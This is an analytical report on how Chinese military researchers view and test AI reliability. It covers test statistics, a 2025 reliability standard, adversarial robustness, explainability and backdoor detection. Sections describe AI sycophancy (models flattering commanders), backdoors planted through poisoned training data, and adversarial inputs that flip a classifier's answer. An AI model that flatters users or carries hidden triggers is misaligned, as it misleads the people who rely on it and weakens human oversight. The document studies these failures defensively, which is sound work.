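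Some of the nuclear fears are about AI that works. Chinese analysts worry that American AI will find and track their country's missiles, threatening China's ability to retaliate. Better testing of the American system would make this fear worse. Other Chinese authors consider the danger exaggerated, since drones with conventional explosives do little damage to hardened silos and would have trouble finding mobile launchers in mountains or submarines in a large ocean.

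The escalation argument also conflicts with older PLA theory. Bresnick notes that official guidance from 2013 treated measured escalation as a possible way to reach political goals, and that Chinese strategists have been fairly confident they could control a conventional crisis. If AI makes a crisis uncontrollable, that strategy becomes much more dangerous for China. But Bresnick saw no sign that the government was about to change its approach, and none of the articles is official guidance.

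### Awareness of the risks, and haste

The PLA's newspaper repeated many of these concerns a year later. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the PLA Daily published in 2023. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, found that 132 discussed intelligentization or the military use of AI. These articles warned that unmanned weapons might act against their operators' intentions, that biased training data might cause malfunctions, and that military operations might move faster than political decisions.

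The articles also responded to ChatGPT. Some explained that it predicts the next word from its training data, so it can only give random answers on military subjects that the data doesn't cover. It also couldn't recognize its own errors or update itself in real time. The rest of the discussion of data repeated the journal articles, adding only that reconnaissance and intercepted communications supply a lot of information, but nobody has labeled it and some of it is enemy deception.

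Newspaper articles can't show how far commanders or weapons buyers have absorbed the warnings, so Takagi's conclusion that the PLA is "deeply aware" of the dangers and limits of AI is too strong. Takagi also counts the articles on particular uses, such as 40 on decision-making and 27 on unmanned weapons, but gives no count for those on dangers. The review does show that Chinese military writers had not overlooked the problems.

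They wanted to go ahead anyway. Some argued that it would be a mistake to judge AI by its current faults, because enough data and artificial neurons would produce new abilities, as they believed ChatGPT had shown. Takagi also reports an analogy to the horse manure that piled up on London's streets in the early 20th century. The manure stopped mattering when cars replaced horses, and many problems of conventional warfare might likewise stop mattering once AI changes how wars are fought. This assumes that new forms of warfare will remove the old problems without creating equally serious ones, which the researchers who warn about escalation would dispute.

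*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a Lancaster University study, found the same impatience over a longer period. It examined 140 CNKI articles from 1988 to 2022 whose titles contained both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事). The great majority urged China to act quickly. The main exception was an article by Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague idea of AI's prospects could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the PLA.

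This finding is compatible with the many misgivings Bresnick found, because the two studies selected different articles and measured different things. Bresnick looked most closely at articles that discussed obstacles. An engineer can believe that AI is unreliable and still want China to develop it as fast as possible, to fix its faults before a rival fixes its own. Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University argued for urgency in 2016, saying that China could catch up late on mechanization and networking, but that a military that fell behind on AI might never recover because a war could come first.

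Several of the researchers Bresnick read warned that competition could push countries to deploy AI systems before testing them properly, and that a malfunction could then cause a conflict to escalate out of control. Researchers in the same literature also urge the PLA to move quickly, which adds to this danger.

### AI that agrees with the commander

On 9 June 2026, the PLA Daily warned about AI sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. The earlier articles barely mentioned this failure. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the newspaper called it a "severe threat" and considered it far more dangerous in the military than in daily life.

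The article blamed the way developers train language models. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so a model can get good ratings by agreeing even when the user is wrong. This can happen without enemy interference, even if the model has all the correct information.

A commander might ask a model to assess a landing at a beach the commander already favors. A sycophantic model would stress the reports that support the choice and ignore a better beach nearby. The PLA Daily article described this as an "information cocoon" that reinforces prejudice and confirms decisions already made. It said tactical and strategic miscalculations, losses and collateral damage would increase as generative AI entered command, intelligence assessment and wargaming.

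Sycophancy weakens human approval as a safeguard, because a human decision-maker protects against a machine's errors only if the two tend to make different mistakes. Suppose 10 of a commander's 100 plans have a serious flaw. An independent adviser who notices 80% of flaws would miss two. A sycophantic adviser who mentions only one flaw in ten would leave nine unmentioned, and the commander would approve those nine plans with more confidence than before.

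*Digital Yes-Men* (2025), a paper in the journal *Global Policy*, examined sycophantic military AI a year before the PLA warning, and Chinese civilians were discussing the same problem in the week of the warning. Workers' Daily's *当心被AI的“甜言蜜语”牵着走* (2026), a comment piece of 12 June, used the term 谄媚性对齐, literally "sycophantic alignment", and advised readers to ask AI explicitly to point out their mistakes. The military warning may therefore reflect current discussion of the topic more than any incident inside the PLA. It still marks a change in emphasis, because earlier authors mostly feared that a model would get the facts wrong, while this warning concerns a model that gets them right but distorts them.

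In November, another PLA Daily article, *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), argued more broadly that uncertainty remains on the battlefield but has become harder to notice, because AI has embedded it in every link of the chain of command. The article accepted that AI lets commanders see further, calculate faster and act more precisely.

### Are these worries propaganda?

A skeptic could argue that the articles exist to convince foreigners that Chinese experts are cautious. China presents itself abroad as a responsible developer of military AI, and its diplomats benefit if foreigners believe this. Chinese authors also know that foreigners read their articles.

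Most of these texts would make poor propaganda for foreigners, however. They appear in Chinese-language specialist journals, and Bresnick argues that authors writing for other Chinese defense experts are unlikely to misrepresent the technology on purpose. China has also made its journals harder to access from abroad, which would undermine a foreign publicity campaign. And much of the content is embarrassing to China, such as the admission that its navy keeps training data on paper.

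The military press also prints warnings for its own troops. *莫让“AI帮手”成泄密缺口* (He Jialong and Chen Xin, 2026), published in PLA Daily, describes a soldier in the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, who wanted an AI app to plan his running training. His platoon leader stopped him as he was about to enter the standards and scoring rules for a five-kilometer run with equipment. Together, such details could reveal how hard the unit trains. The unit now issues cards that remind soldiers what to consider before they type. One of its leaders said that soldiers should use AI without letting it get "out of control" (失控). The leader was referring to careless use of a phone, though diplomats use the same word for runaway machines.

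Researchers writing for a Chinese audience may still be insincere. An engineer who wants research funding has a reason to describe a problem as urgent, and a scholar of arms control may repeat the government's position to please an editor. The argument that American AI threatens nuclear stability serves Chinese diplomacy, so it is weaker evidence of what researchers privately believe. Complaints about unlabeled data, poor sensors and missing standards are the most credible part of the record, because they don't improve China's image and people who work with the equipment have reason to make them.

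### Trust as a military requirement

Many of the authors want trustworthy AI because they expect untrustworthy AI to perform badly in combat. Bresnick found that they also worried about civilian deaths and attacks on friendly forces. They argued that soldiers who distrust a system will use it poorly or leave it switched off, in which case the military gains nothing from it. A study of how AI could improve air and missile defense was among the articles that predicted more work on explainability.

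This motive makes the concern more believable, because a military that did not care about foreign opinion would still have it. It also limits what the concern covers. A military that wants effective weapons has good reason to reduce false alarms, protect its training data and stop drones from attacking its own side, but much less reason to slow its operations so that an opponent has time to think. An air-defense system that identified aircraft correctly 99.9% of the time would satisfy an engineer who wanted operators to trust it. But commanders would also be tempted to leave the decision to it, and the escalation argument starts from that risk.

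## How do they test whether military AI is reliable?

Chinese engineers have published long lists of tests for intelligent systems but very few test results. The lists combine classical reliability engineering, which counts failures over many trials, with newer checks for learned software. A standard from September 2025 partly addresses the earlier complaint that China lacked good ways to test intelligent weapons, but it does not specify how many trials are enough.

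### Counting trials

Suppose a buyer wants a fuse that works at least 99% of the time. A tester fires n fuses and accepts the design only if all of them work. If the true reliability is R and the trials are independent, the chance that all n succeed is R^n. The tester wants a design that falls short of the requirement to have little chance of passing by luck. At a confidence level C, that chance can be no more than 1 − C:

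R^n ≤ 1 − C, so n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 99% reliability at 90% confidence, the formula gives ln(0.10) / ln(0.99) = 229.1, so the tester needs 230 trials without a failure. For 99.9% reliability at 95% confidence, it gives 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995, which would take more than eight years at one flight a day. To allow for one failure in the first example, the tester has to plan 388 trials from the start instead of 230.

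"90% confidence" here means that a design less than 99% reliable would pass the test less than one time in ten, not that a design that passes has a 90% chance of being at least 99% reliable.

The formula works only if the trials are independent. Most image classifiers produce the same output every time they process the same picture, so testing one picture 230 times amounts to a single trial. In a field test, if a drone passes over the same truck 23 times a day for ten days, the passes within a day are not fully independent, because the light and terrain hardly change. If each day counts as one trial, ten successful days support a claim of only 79% reliability at 90% confidence, because 0.794^10 is about 0.1.

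The trials also have to resemble real use. If a drone passes 230 trials in clear weather but can't see through smoke, and a tenth of its missions involve smoke, its reliability is at most 90%. If an enemy notices the weakness and uses smoke half the time, that maximum falls to 50%. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, a list of recommended practices for testing military AI, therefore calls for data from conditions as close as possible to those of real use. It acknowledges that such data may be scarce, because militaries get few chances to observe enemy targets and adversaries try to stop them. Testers may then have to add synthetic data, which is only as realistic as its makers' assumptions about the enemy.

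### Hardware wears out, software changes

Classical reliability methods were developed for hardware. *Exploration of the Development Trend of Software Support in Intelligent Weapon* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual "bathtub curve" of hardware failures. The failure rate is high at first as manufacturing defects appear, stays low for years, and rises again as parts wear out. Software fails because of logical errors, new user demands or changes in its setting, rather than wear. Replacing a failed part restores hardware to its earlier condition, whereas correcting a program can make it more reliable than before, unless the correction introduces a new fault.

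That condition is harder to meet with software trained on data. An engineer who corrects one line of ordinary code can often work out which functions it affects, but retraining a model on more pictures of trucks may change millions of parameters, including those it uses to recognize buses. Strictly speaking, the old trials tested a different model, so the count of trials should restart from zero.

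Chen and colleagues admire foreign forces for updating their software often. They report that the developers of Russia's Lancet-3 attack drone used battlefield data to raise its accuracy in recognizing armored vehicles from 65% to 89% by 2025. Frequent updates may well produce a better weapon, but they leave less time to test each version, so a team that releases a new model every month can't run 2,995 flights on each one.

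The article, which refers to the PLA as "our army", also acknowledges that space, cost and safety prevent testers from recreating extreme combat conditions in live trials, so some software defects come to light only in battle. It recommends digital twins, which are computer models that track the state of a real piece of equipment. Testers could run a ship's digital twin through thousands of simulated storms, sensor faults and missile attacks overnight.

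They say, though, that most Chinese equipment doesn't yet have a complete digital twin, and that existing models mainly simulate hardware. They give the example of a warship's combat system whose twin can't show how the fire-control software reaches its results or where it fails. Even a good twin wouldn't provide independent evidence that the AI is reliable if developers had trained it in the same simulation. If the simulated radar never produced a certain kind of false echo, the AI wouldn't have learned to handle it, and the test wouldn't reveal the gap.

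### A standard for "complex intelligent systems"

The most detailed Chinese text on the subject is *Technical requirements for reliability of complex intelligent systems* (T/CICC 35012-2025), which the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC) issued and put into effect on 12 September 2025. CICC is an academic society founded in 2012. A description on the bookselling site AbeBooks places it under the China Association for Science and Technology, so it isn't a PLA body.

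The standard defines a "complex intelligent system" as one that uses machine learning or similar methods to perceive, reason, decide and act in an open and uncertain environment. Its reliability is its ability to keep performance within an acceptable range, in a specified environment and over a specified period, despite drifting data, adversarial interference or failed components. Like the Tsinghua glossary's definition, this adds resistance to attacks to the classical one. Two engineers could therefore report very different reliability for the same drone if only one of them included attacks.

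The requirements cover three objects:

- **Data** includes everything developers use to train, validate and test the system, as well as what it receives in operation.
- **The model** includes its structure, its parameters and the rules for handling its output.
- **The platform** is the hardware and software that runs the model.

The standard's definition of a complex system includes people, but they are not one of these three objects. A short clause later in the standard covers human reliability, with proposed experiments on workload, time pressure and handing control back to a person.

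Chinese standards distinguish between what users must do (应), should do (宜) and may do (可). Under T/CICC 35012-2025, developers must include interference, both alone and in combination, in the training data, and test data must cover extreme and borderline conditions. Developers must also check that results stay stable when they train and test on different parts of the data. The model must output a confidence level, and developers must decide what happens when confidence is low, such as having a person review the case. They must also keep at least one stable earlier version to return to if a new one fails.

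The chapter on testing describes 18 optional methods. In boundary testing, testers feed the system values at, just inside and well beyond its limits, and check whether it rejects the input or falls back to a safer mode. They report results for rare events separately, because a good overall average could obscure poor results on those events. In failure-based testing, they work from a list of ways the system could go wrong and deliberately cause each one, for instance by cutting a communications link. Each high-risk failure needs at least one test that others can repeat.

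Another method checks whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model gives 1,000 identifications a confidence of 90%, about 900 should be correct. If only 700 are, an officer who relies on the displayed figure will trust the system too much. A model can have this fault even if its overall accuracy meets the contract's requirement.

The standard covers seven stages of a system's life, from concept to disposal. Developers have to reassess the system when its data drifts, its performance declines or its setting changes. This is close to whole-life assurance, but the standard doesn't include a method for combining the evidence into an argument that a particular weapon is fit for a particular mission.

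### What the scores leave out

The standard contains 36 numbered formulas. The table explains six measures that matter for a military user.

| Measure | Calculation | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time between failures | Operating hours divided by failures | How serious the failures were |
| Probability of failure on demand | Failed requests divided by all requests | Whether the requests resembled combat |
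| Task success ratio | Successful tasks divided by all tasks | How few tasks the testers tried |
| Coverage | Share of possible combinations of conditions with at least one data point | How thin the data are for each combination |
| Average robust accuracy | Mean accuracy across several kinds of disturbance | One disturbance that always defeats the model |
| Pass-all rate | Share of samples the model gets right under every disturbance | Disturbances that nobody tested |

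The task success ratio is the measure closest to the classical approach, but the standard sets neither a minimum number of trials nor a pass mark. Ten successes in ten trials and 1,000 in 1,000 both score 100%. At 90% confidence, the first result supports a reliability of at least about 79%, and the second at least about 99.8%. A buyer who copied the measure into a contract without specifying the number of trials would learn little about the risk from the resulting percentage.

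For weapons, the pass-all rate is more informative than the average. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time under nine kinds of disturbance and never right under a tenth. Its average is 85.5%, but its pass-all rate is zero. The tenth disturbance might be rare in peacetime, but an enemy who discovered it would use it constantly in war.

The number of combinations of test conditions quickly becomes too large to cover. If ten conditions, such as light, range and speed, each have ten levels, there are 10 billion combinations, and a million records can cover at most 0.01% of them. Testers therefore have to choose which combinations matter, and they can't use the formula to do it.

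Some formulas also contain small errors. For example, the one for mean time between failures multiplies a number of hours by 100%. CICC's *Technical requirements for testability of complex intelligent systems* (2025), a companion standard from November, has a more serious mistake. It defines the probability of contaminating test data as the share of tests in which no contamination occurred, so a system that never contaminates the data would score 100%. Applying the formula to a real system would probably have revealed the mistake.

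The companion standard measures how easy a system is to test. It adds a fourth meaning of "controllability" to the three in Chinese writing on AI, which is that testers can set the inputs, environment and random numbers and reproduce them later.

Testers combine nine such qualities into a grade from A to E, using weights that experts choose separately for each system. Suppose a system scores 0.4 on controllability and 0.95 on the other eight qualities. If controllability counts for 5% of the total, the overall score is 0.92, an A. If it counts for 30%, the score is 0.79, a C. A system can therefore get an A despite a serious weakness, and grades for different weapons are comparable only if the experts used the same weights.

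### Who wrote it, and who has to follow it?

Seventeen organizations drafted the reliability standard. Beihang University and its affiliates are listed first. The others include two institutes of the state shipbuilding group, an ordnance industry software evaluation center and an institute of the state defense company China Electronics Technology Group. The list also includes the University of Warwick in Britain and China Agricultural University. None of the 17 is identifiable as a PLA unit.

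The list shows that people who build Chinese military equipment helped write the standard, but the text never mentions weapons. Several of its measures, such as the cost of downtime in yuan per hour, suit a commercial computer service better. It is a "group standard", meaning an association issued it, and it doesn't name anyone who has to comply. A military buyer could make it binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

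CICC issued several such texts that autumn. *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* (2025), which covers verification tests for unmanned systems that work together, appeared on 29 September. *Technical requirements for functional safety of complex intelligent systems* (2025) followed on 20 November, along with the testability standard.

China's national military standards, known as GJB, would carry more weight, but a search of open sources found no published GJB devoted to AI. Civil plans are much easier to find. The *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and other bodies, set out how China should write standards for its AI industry.

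The military may have secret AI standards, so the lack of a public one doesn't prove that none exists. But two pieces of evidence suggest at least a partial gap. The CICC reliability standard lists 14 other documents, all civil or international, although its drafters would have had reason to cite a suitable GJB if they could. Chen and colleagues also write that the PLA has no standards or manuals for supporting military software once it is in service.

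The PLA has a general software standard, GJB 5000B, which assesses how well an organization develops and maintains software. According to Chen and colleagues, several thousand defense firms have certificates under it, and it has helped cut defects in military software by 20%, though they don't explain how anyone measured the reduction. A firm can manage its code and records well and still train a model on unrepresentative images, so a certificate is weak evidence that any particular AI system is reliable.

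### Systems that make decisions

Testers can compare an image classifier's answers with a list of correct labels. They often have no such list for a system that recommends where to send aircraft, because several choices may be reasonable and the outcome depends on what the enemy does.

*Autonomous Ability Evaluation Method for Intelligent Decision System Based on Machine Learning* (Yang, Guo et al., 2025) proposes scoring reliability by robustness and generalization, which is performance in situations unlike the training data. Its software platform has one module that generates test cases and two that calculate the scores. The abstract describes the platform but reports no scores for any system.

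To illustrate the two scores, suppose an air combat program wins 90 of 100 simulated fights like those in its training. It wins only 70 of 100 fights against unfamiliar aircraft, which suggests that it generalizes poorly. When testers repeat the familiar fights with errors in its position data, it wins only 60, so it also lacks robustness. All three results depend on the opponent, since a program that beats a scripted enemy 90% of the time may lose to a pilot who studies its habits.

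Groups of weapons are even harder to test. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Discussion on the Test of Intelligent Equipment System*, stress complexity and emergence, meaning behavior that appears only when parts interact. If drones don't affect one another, testers can multiply their individual success rates to get the chance that all of them succeed. That calculation no longer holds once the drones share data and avoid each other, because one drone's mistake can mislead the others. Testers have to test the group as a whole, and again whenever its size or membership changes. The authors' only listed affiliation is a numbered branch office in Jiuquan, Gansu province, so outsiders can't tell what equipment they work with.

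*Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Military Application* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, proposes principles, indicators and methods for judging generative AI, including language models, in military use. The paper is four pages long, and its abstract mentions no experiment. The Chinese Flight Test Establishment and Northwestern Polytechnical University contributed to *Recent Progress of AI-Based Intelligent Air-Confrontation Technology Test and Verification Framework* (2025), a review of how AI for air combat is tested and verified.

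### Should AI judge the tests?

Trials of intelligent systems produce more data than people can read. If 100 drones each record 50 values ten times a second, an hour-long exercise yields 180 million readings, along with video and radio messages. *Preliminary exploration of test data analysis technology for intelligent system* (Jin and Bao, 2026) proposes using a large language model to help analyze this data.

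They see a mismatch between the data, which are specific to each military system, and the new questions analysts ask. They propose an overall architecture for an analysis system built around a language model and combined with causal inference, a set of methods for separating causes from coincidences. For example, if a drone misses more targets on windy days, the reason might be that an inexperienced crew happened to fly on most of them. Analysts who simply compared windy and calm days would attribute the extra misses to the wind. With causal methods, they would compare windy and calm flights by the same crew, or adjust for the difference in crews.

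Jin and Bao call this approach feasible, but their abstract reports no trial of it. The journal received the paper in January 2024 and published it in May 2026, and much of the language-model research it cites dates from 2023 or earlier. Current models are far more capable, so a trial today would probably go better than one in early 2024.

A more capable judge may still make the same mistakes as the system it tests. Suppose both learned to detect grey water instead of warships. When the system misses a warship in blue water, the judge misses it too and records a success, so the test report overstates the system's reliability.

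The trial formula shows how much the judge's ability to spot failures matters. Suppose a weapon must be 99% reliable but fails 2% of the time. If the judge spots every failure, the weapon has about a 1% chance of getting through 230 trials without a recorded failure. That chance rises to 16% if the judge spots only 40% of failures, and to 63% if it spots only 10%. More trials help only up to a point, because they can't reveal a kind of failure that the judge never recognizes.

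The CICC reliability standard also covers a closely related problem, the failure of backup systems. It requires critical tasks to use redundant or varied models, such as two types of neural network that vote on an answer. It lists ways to look for common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several components. One of them, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures also affects the others. If two programs each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail in 0.01% of cases. If a tenth of their failures are shared, both fail in about 0.11% of cases, roughly 11 times as often.

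The same reasoning applies to a system and its AI judge. The judge gives better protection if it uses different data from the system, and preferably different sensors. A different type of network is not enough, because two networks with different structures can both learn the rule about grey water if they train on the same pictures. Military secrecy makes separate data hard to find, since few organizations have suitable data and theirs may come from the same exercises.

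AI is safer for searching test data than for making the final judgment. If it flags 500 unusual moments in 180 million readings, people can examine those 500 and a random sample of the rest. Testers can measure what it misses by planting known faults in the data. If it finds 90 of 100, it probably misses about a tenth of faults of that kind, though the result is a weaker guide to faults nobody thought to plant. Instruments offer a more independent check of physical outcomes, because a radar can measure how far a missile landed from its aim point without any data on how the missile chose its path. No instrument can measure whether the vehicle at that point was a lawful target, so people would have to review targeting decisions.

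## How do they try to make it robust and explainable?

The remedies Chinese researchers propose for fragile and opaque models come largely from civilian AI. The researchers expose models to interference during training, look for hidden tampering, and try to show users what an answer depends on. It is much less clear how far the results apply to combat. In one of the more fully documented studies, a model that predicts wargame winners beat its rivals by nine percentage points, a difference of just two matches.

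### How a small change flips an answer

Adversarial examples are inputs altered to fool a model. They do more harm than random noise of the same size because the adversary chooses the alteration that does the most damage.

Suppose an air-defense system separates drones from birds by the strength of the radar echo (x₁) and how much the echo flutters (x₂), both on a scale from 0 to 1. It calculates

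score = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.2

and reports a drone if the score is above zero. A drone with a strength of 0.6 and a flutter of 0.4 scores 0.2, so the system gets it right. Now let each feature change by at most 0.05. The worst change lowers the strength to 0.55 and raises the flutter to 0.45. The score falls to −0.05, and the system reports a bird.

The most an adversary can lower the score is the limit on each change times the total size of the weights, here 0.05 × (2 + 3) = 0.25. If each feature moved up or down by 0.05 at random, only one of the four combinations would flip the answer. The gap between worst-case and random changes is much greater when there are more inputs. In an image of 10,000 pixels where every weight is 0.01 in size, changing each pixel by 0.01 moves the score by 1 if every change is in the worst direction, but typically by about 0.01 if the directions are random.

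The standard defense is adversarial training, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues set out in a 2018 conference paper. It looks for the model parameters θ that achieve

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training input, y is its correct label, and δ is a change no larger than ε. L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and E is the average over the training examples. The inner part finds the most damaging change to each input. The outer part adjusts the model to keep the average error low despite those changes.

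In the drone example, this training might produce the formula 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5. The same drone now scores 0.3, and the worst change lowers its score only to 0.15, so the system still reports a drone. But a bird with a strength of 0.6 and a flutter of 0.5, which the first formula identified correctly, now scores 0.2, so the system reports it as a drone too. Robust models often lose some accuracy on ordinary inputs.

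They also take longer to train. No simple formula gives the worst change for a large network, so the training program has to search for it in steps. With ten search steps for each ordinary training step, training takes about 11 times the usual computing. In *Artificial Intelligence Resilience*, a review of the field, Li Mohan, Xu Yixiao and colleagues (2026) put the extra computing for some robust training methods at more than ten times that of ordinary training. They also found that the methods usually make a model less useful. A military that retrained its drones every month would need the extra computing each time.

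The protection covers only changes within the limit ε. A camouflage net over a truck changes far more than that, so a good score against small changes is weak evidence of how the model will handle the net.

### Scarce and uncertain data

Much Chinese work on recognizing targets still deals with the shortage of training data. Wang and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, reviewed more than 100 Chinese journal articles and news pieces from January 2024 to July 2025. Some authors wanted to collect or synthesize more data, and others wanted algorithms that need less.

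Shi Songhao and Wang Xiaodan, for example, take the second approach in a 2024 paper in the *Journal of Air Force Engineering University*. They propose a way to fine-tune a recognition model on a small number of synthetic aperture radar images. This type of radar builds detailed images from a moving antenna and works at night and through cloud. A model that has already learned general features needs fewer new examples than one trained from scratch. But with only 20 images of a new type of ship, it may learn to recognize the viewing angle instead of the ship.

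Li Mohan's review describes domain randomization, in which developers vary the physics and appearance of a simulated world so that the model learns to ignore those variations. For example, a simulated drone might fly in hundreds of kinds of light and wind. The method helps only with conditions the developers thought to vary.

Other researchers try to measure how uncertain a model should be. *A New Qualitative Measurement Method of Game Situation Cognitive Uncertainty* (Wang, Sun et al., 2025) applies the rules that laboratories use for measuring instruments to deep-learning models that assess a contest between opponents. It distinguishes uncertainty in the data from uncertainty in the model. The researchers work at the Beijing Aerospace Institute for Metrology and Measurement and published the paper in a journal on missiles and space vehicles.

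The usual laboratory rule combines independent errors in the inputs:

u² = Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² uᵢ²

Each input's uncertainty uᵢ is weighted by how strongly that input affects the result. Suppose a threat score is 0.6 times one sensor reading plus 0.8 times another, with uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.05. The combined uncertainty is √(0.0036 + 0.0016), or about 0.07. If the alarm threshold is 0.50, a score of 0.55 exceeds it by less than the uncertainty, so the true value could be below the threshold. An operator who saw only the score wouldn't know that.

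The institute's researchers checked their method with Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random inputs and measures how widely the results spread. They report that the simulation confirmed the method's accuracy, but it can do so only for the input errors they assumed. An enemy who feeds false signals to a sensor can cause much larger errors.

### Predicting and explaining a wargame

In *An Interpretable Wargame Situation Prediction Method Based on Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Shang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the winner of a simulated land battle and identify the moments that mattered most. They work at Chongqing University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, both civilian institutions, but the RAND team includes the paper among studies relevant to PLA decision-making.

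Their model, WarGraph, learned from records of 108 matches that people played against each other in 2021. Each match supplied 1,800 snapshots. For each snapshot, WarGraph builds four networks of relationships:

- which map cells have a clear view of each other
- which units have spotted which
- which units are attacking which
- which cell each unit occupies

It condenses the four networks into a short list of numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then processes the 1,800 lists in order and predicts the winner.

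WarGraph reached an accuracy of 90.91%, against 81.82% for the best of eight alternatives. The researchers trained on 80% of the matches and tested on the rest, about 22, so these percentages correspond to 20 and 18 correct predictions. The 95% confidence interval for WarGraph's accuracy runs from about 71% to 99%.

WarGraph's lead also depends on its settings. In the six results that Chen and colleagues tabulate, it got 20 matches right twice, 19 twice and 18 twice. They describe a training set and a test set but no third set for choosing between settings. If they used the test matches to choose the best settings, the model would probably do worse on new matches.

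WarGraph also makes its prediction late, using a record that runs into the closing stage of the match. This suits a review after an exercise, but a commander in the middle of a battle would need to know how accurate WarGraph is after the first 300 snapshots.

The explanations come from "attention", weights that determine how much each moment contributes to the model's calculation. The researchers plotted these weights for 30 matches and studied four of them closely, listing the ten moments with the highest weights in each. Many of these moments fell in the middle of the match or near snapshot 1,300, and the researchers interpreted clusters of them as periods of heavy fighting. They do not report testing the explanations on players or officers.

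A high weight shows that the model drew on a moment, but that moment may not have decided the battle. One check would be to delete the ten moments with the highest weights and see whether the prediction changes more often than after deleting ten random ones. Researchers could also show officers a mix of correct and incorrect predictions, give explanations to only half the officers, and compare how many errors each group noticed. Explanations that made officers more confident but no better at finding errors would do harm.

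More data would make such comparisons more reliable. Pan, Xian and colleagues (2025) built a public dataset of 260,000 samples from an army wargame, described in *Situation Mathematical Expression Method of Situational Awareness in Wargame*. The lead author works at the PLA's Rocket Force University of Engineering, and one co-author, Ni Wancheng, also worked on WarGraph. The samples are slices of longer records, so many come from the same match. A fair test has to put all the slices of a match in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the model could score well by recognizing a match from its training data.

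### Explaining a drone's choice to a pilot

*A Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Interpretable Method for Intelligent Air Combat* (2025), by Xiong Wei, Zhang Dong and colleagues, mostly at Northwestern Polytechnical University, covers drones that fly alongside a piloted aircraft. The drones learn tactics through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in simulation and gets rewards for good results. Pilots find these tactics hard to understand or trust.

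The method first uses a statistical model to find the points in a flight path where the drone made an important decision. It then uses the Shapley value, a measure from game theory, to work out how much each input contributed to each decision.

Suppose a drone's preference for turning left is 0.2 when it has no information, 0.5 when it has only the distance to the enemy, 0.4 when it has only the angle, and 0.9 when it has both. Distance raises the preference by 0.3 if the drone gets it first and by 0.5 if it gets it second, so distance's share of the rise is the average, 0.4. Angle's share, calculated the same way, is 0.3, and the two shares add up to the full rise of 0.7. With 20 inputs there are over a million combinations, so programs usually estimate the shares from a sample of them.

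The researchers also used the results to redesign the drone's inputs, and they report that this made the model easier to interpret without making the drone fly worse. A pilot who learns that distance mattered most can notice a wrong distance reading, but still has to judge whether turning left was a good idea, possibly in a few seconds.

### Finding hidden backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden response that someone plants in a model, often through its training data. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary accuracy tests rarely expose a backdoor because the test inputs don't contain the trigger.

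*Research on method and architecture for defense assessment of artificial intelligence backdoors* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a common standard for comparing defenses against AI backdoors. Researchers had previously evaluated these defenses by different criteria. The RAND team cites the paper when crediting the PLA's Army Research Institute with a framework for assessing how vulnerable various PLA AI systems are, but the paper does not assess the PLA's own systems.

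The framework evaluates defenses that inspect training data mainly by how accurately they detect backdoors. For defenses that inspect or repair a model, it focuses on the attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that still produce the attacker's chosen answer.

Neither detection accuracy nor attack success rate is enough on its own. If 100 of 10,000 training pictures are poisoned, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate, so testers also have to count how many of the 100 it finds. A repair that ruins the model may bring the attack success rate close to zero, so testers also have to check the repaired model's accuracy on normal inputs.

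Two of the authors' names, Xie Tian and Yi Ping, also appear on BackdoorMBTI, a benchmark by Yu, Xie and colleagues (2024) for comparing backdoor defenses on several types of data. Its code is public, so other researchers can rerun the comparisons, which is rarely possible with Chinese military work.

Other military institutions study the same threat. *Overview of Backdoor Attacks and Detection in Intelligent Software* (2024), by Xiao Ziqin, Shi Yaqing and colleagues at the PLA's Army Engineering University, reviews detection methods. *Survey of Backdoor Attack and Defense Algorithms Based on Federated Learning*, by Liu, Guo and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology, examines a form of training in which each participant trains a model on its own data and sends only the changes in the model to a central server. This might appeal to a secretive military because units could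 cooperate without sharing secret records. But the server can't see how participants produced their changes, which a malicious participant can exploit.

The Academy of Military Sciences has looked at using AI to find such flaws. *AI-Assisted Security Testing Techniques for Intelligent Systems* (Chen Yongkang, Li Hu and colleagues, 2024) reviews ways to build test sets and generate test cases automatically.

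### Four parts of resilience

Li Mohan's review groups these efforts under resilience, a system's ability to keep working through attacks, faults and change, and to recover afterwards. Fang Binxing, a computer scientist best known for his role in building China's internet censorship system, co-wrote it. The review is mainly about critical infrastructure such as power grids, not weapons. The table shows the review's four parts of resilience and a weakness Li and colleagues identify in each.

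| Part | What the system can do | Typical methods | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness (稳健性) | Give steady, accurate answers despite noise or new conditions | More varied data, adversarial training | High computing cost |
| Defensibility (防御力) | Recognize and block attacks and tampering | Limits on information, attack detection, decoys | Attackers adapt to known defenses |
| Recoverability (复原力) | Return quickly to normal after damage | Monitoring, return to an earlier version, backdoor removal | Often needs clean data or a second model |
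| Evolvability (进化力) | Improve as tasks and threats change | Continual learning | New training can erase old skills |

Most of the research is on the first two parts. Li and colleagues want more work on recovery, which would be valuable in war because some attacks will succeed.

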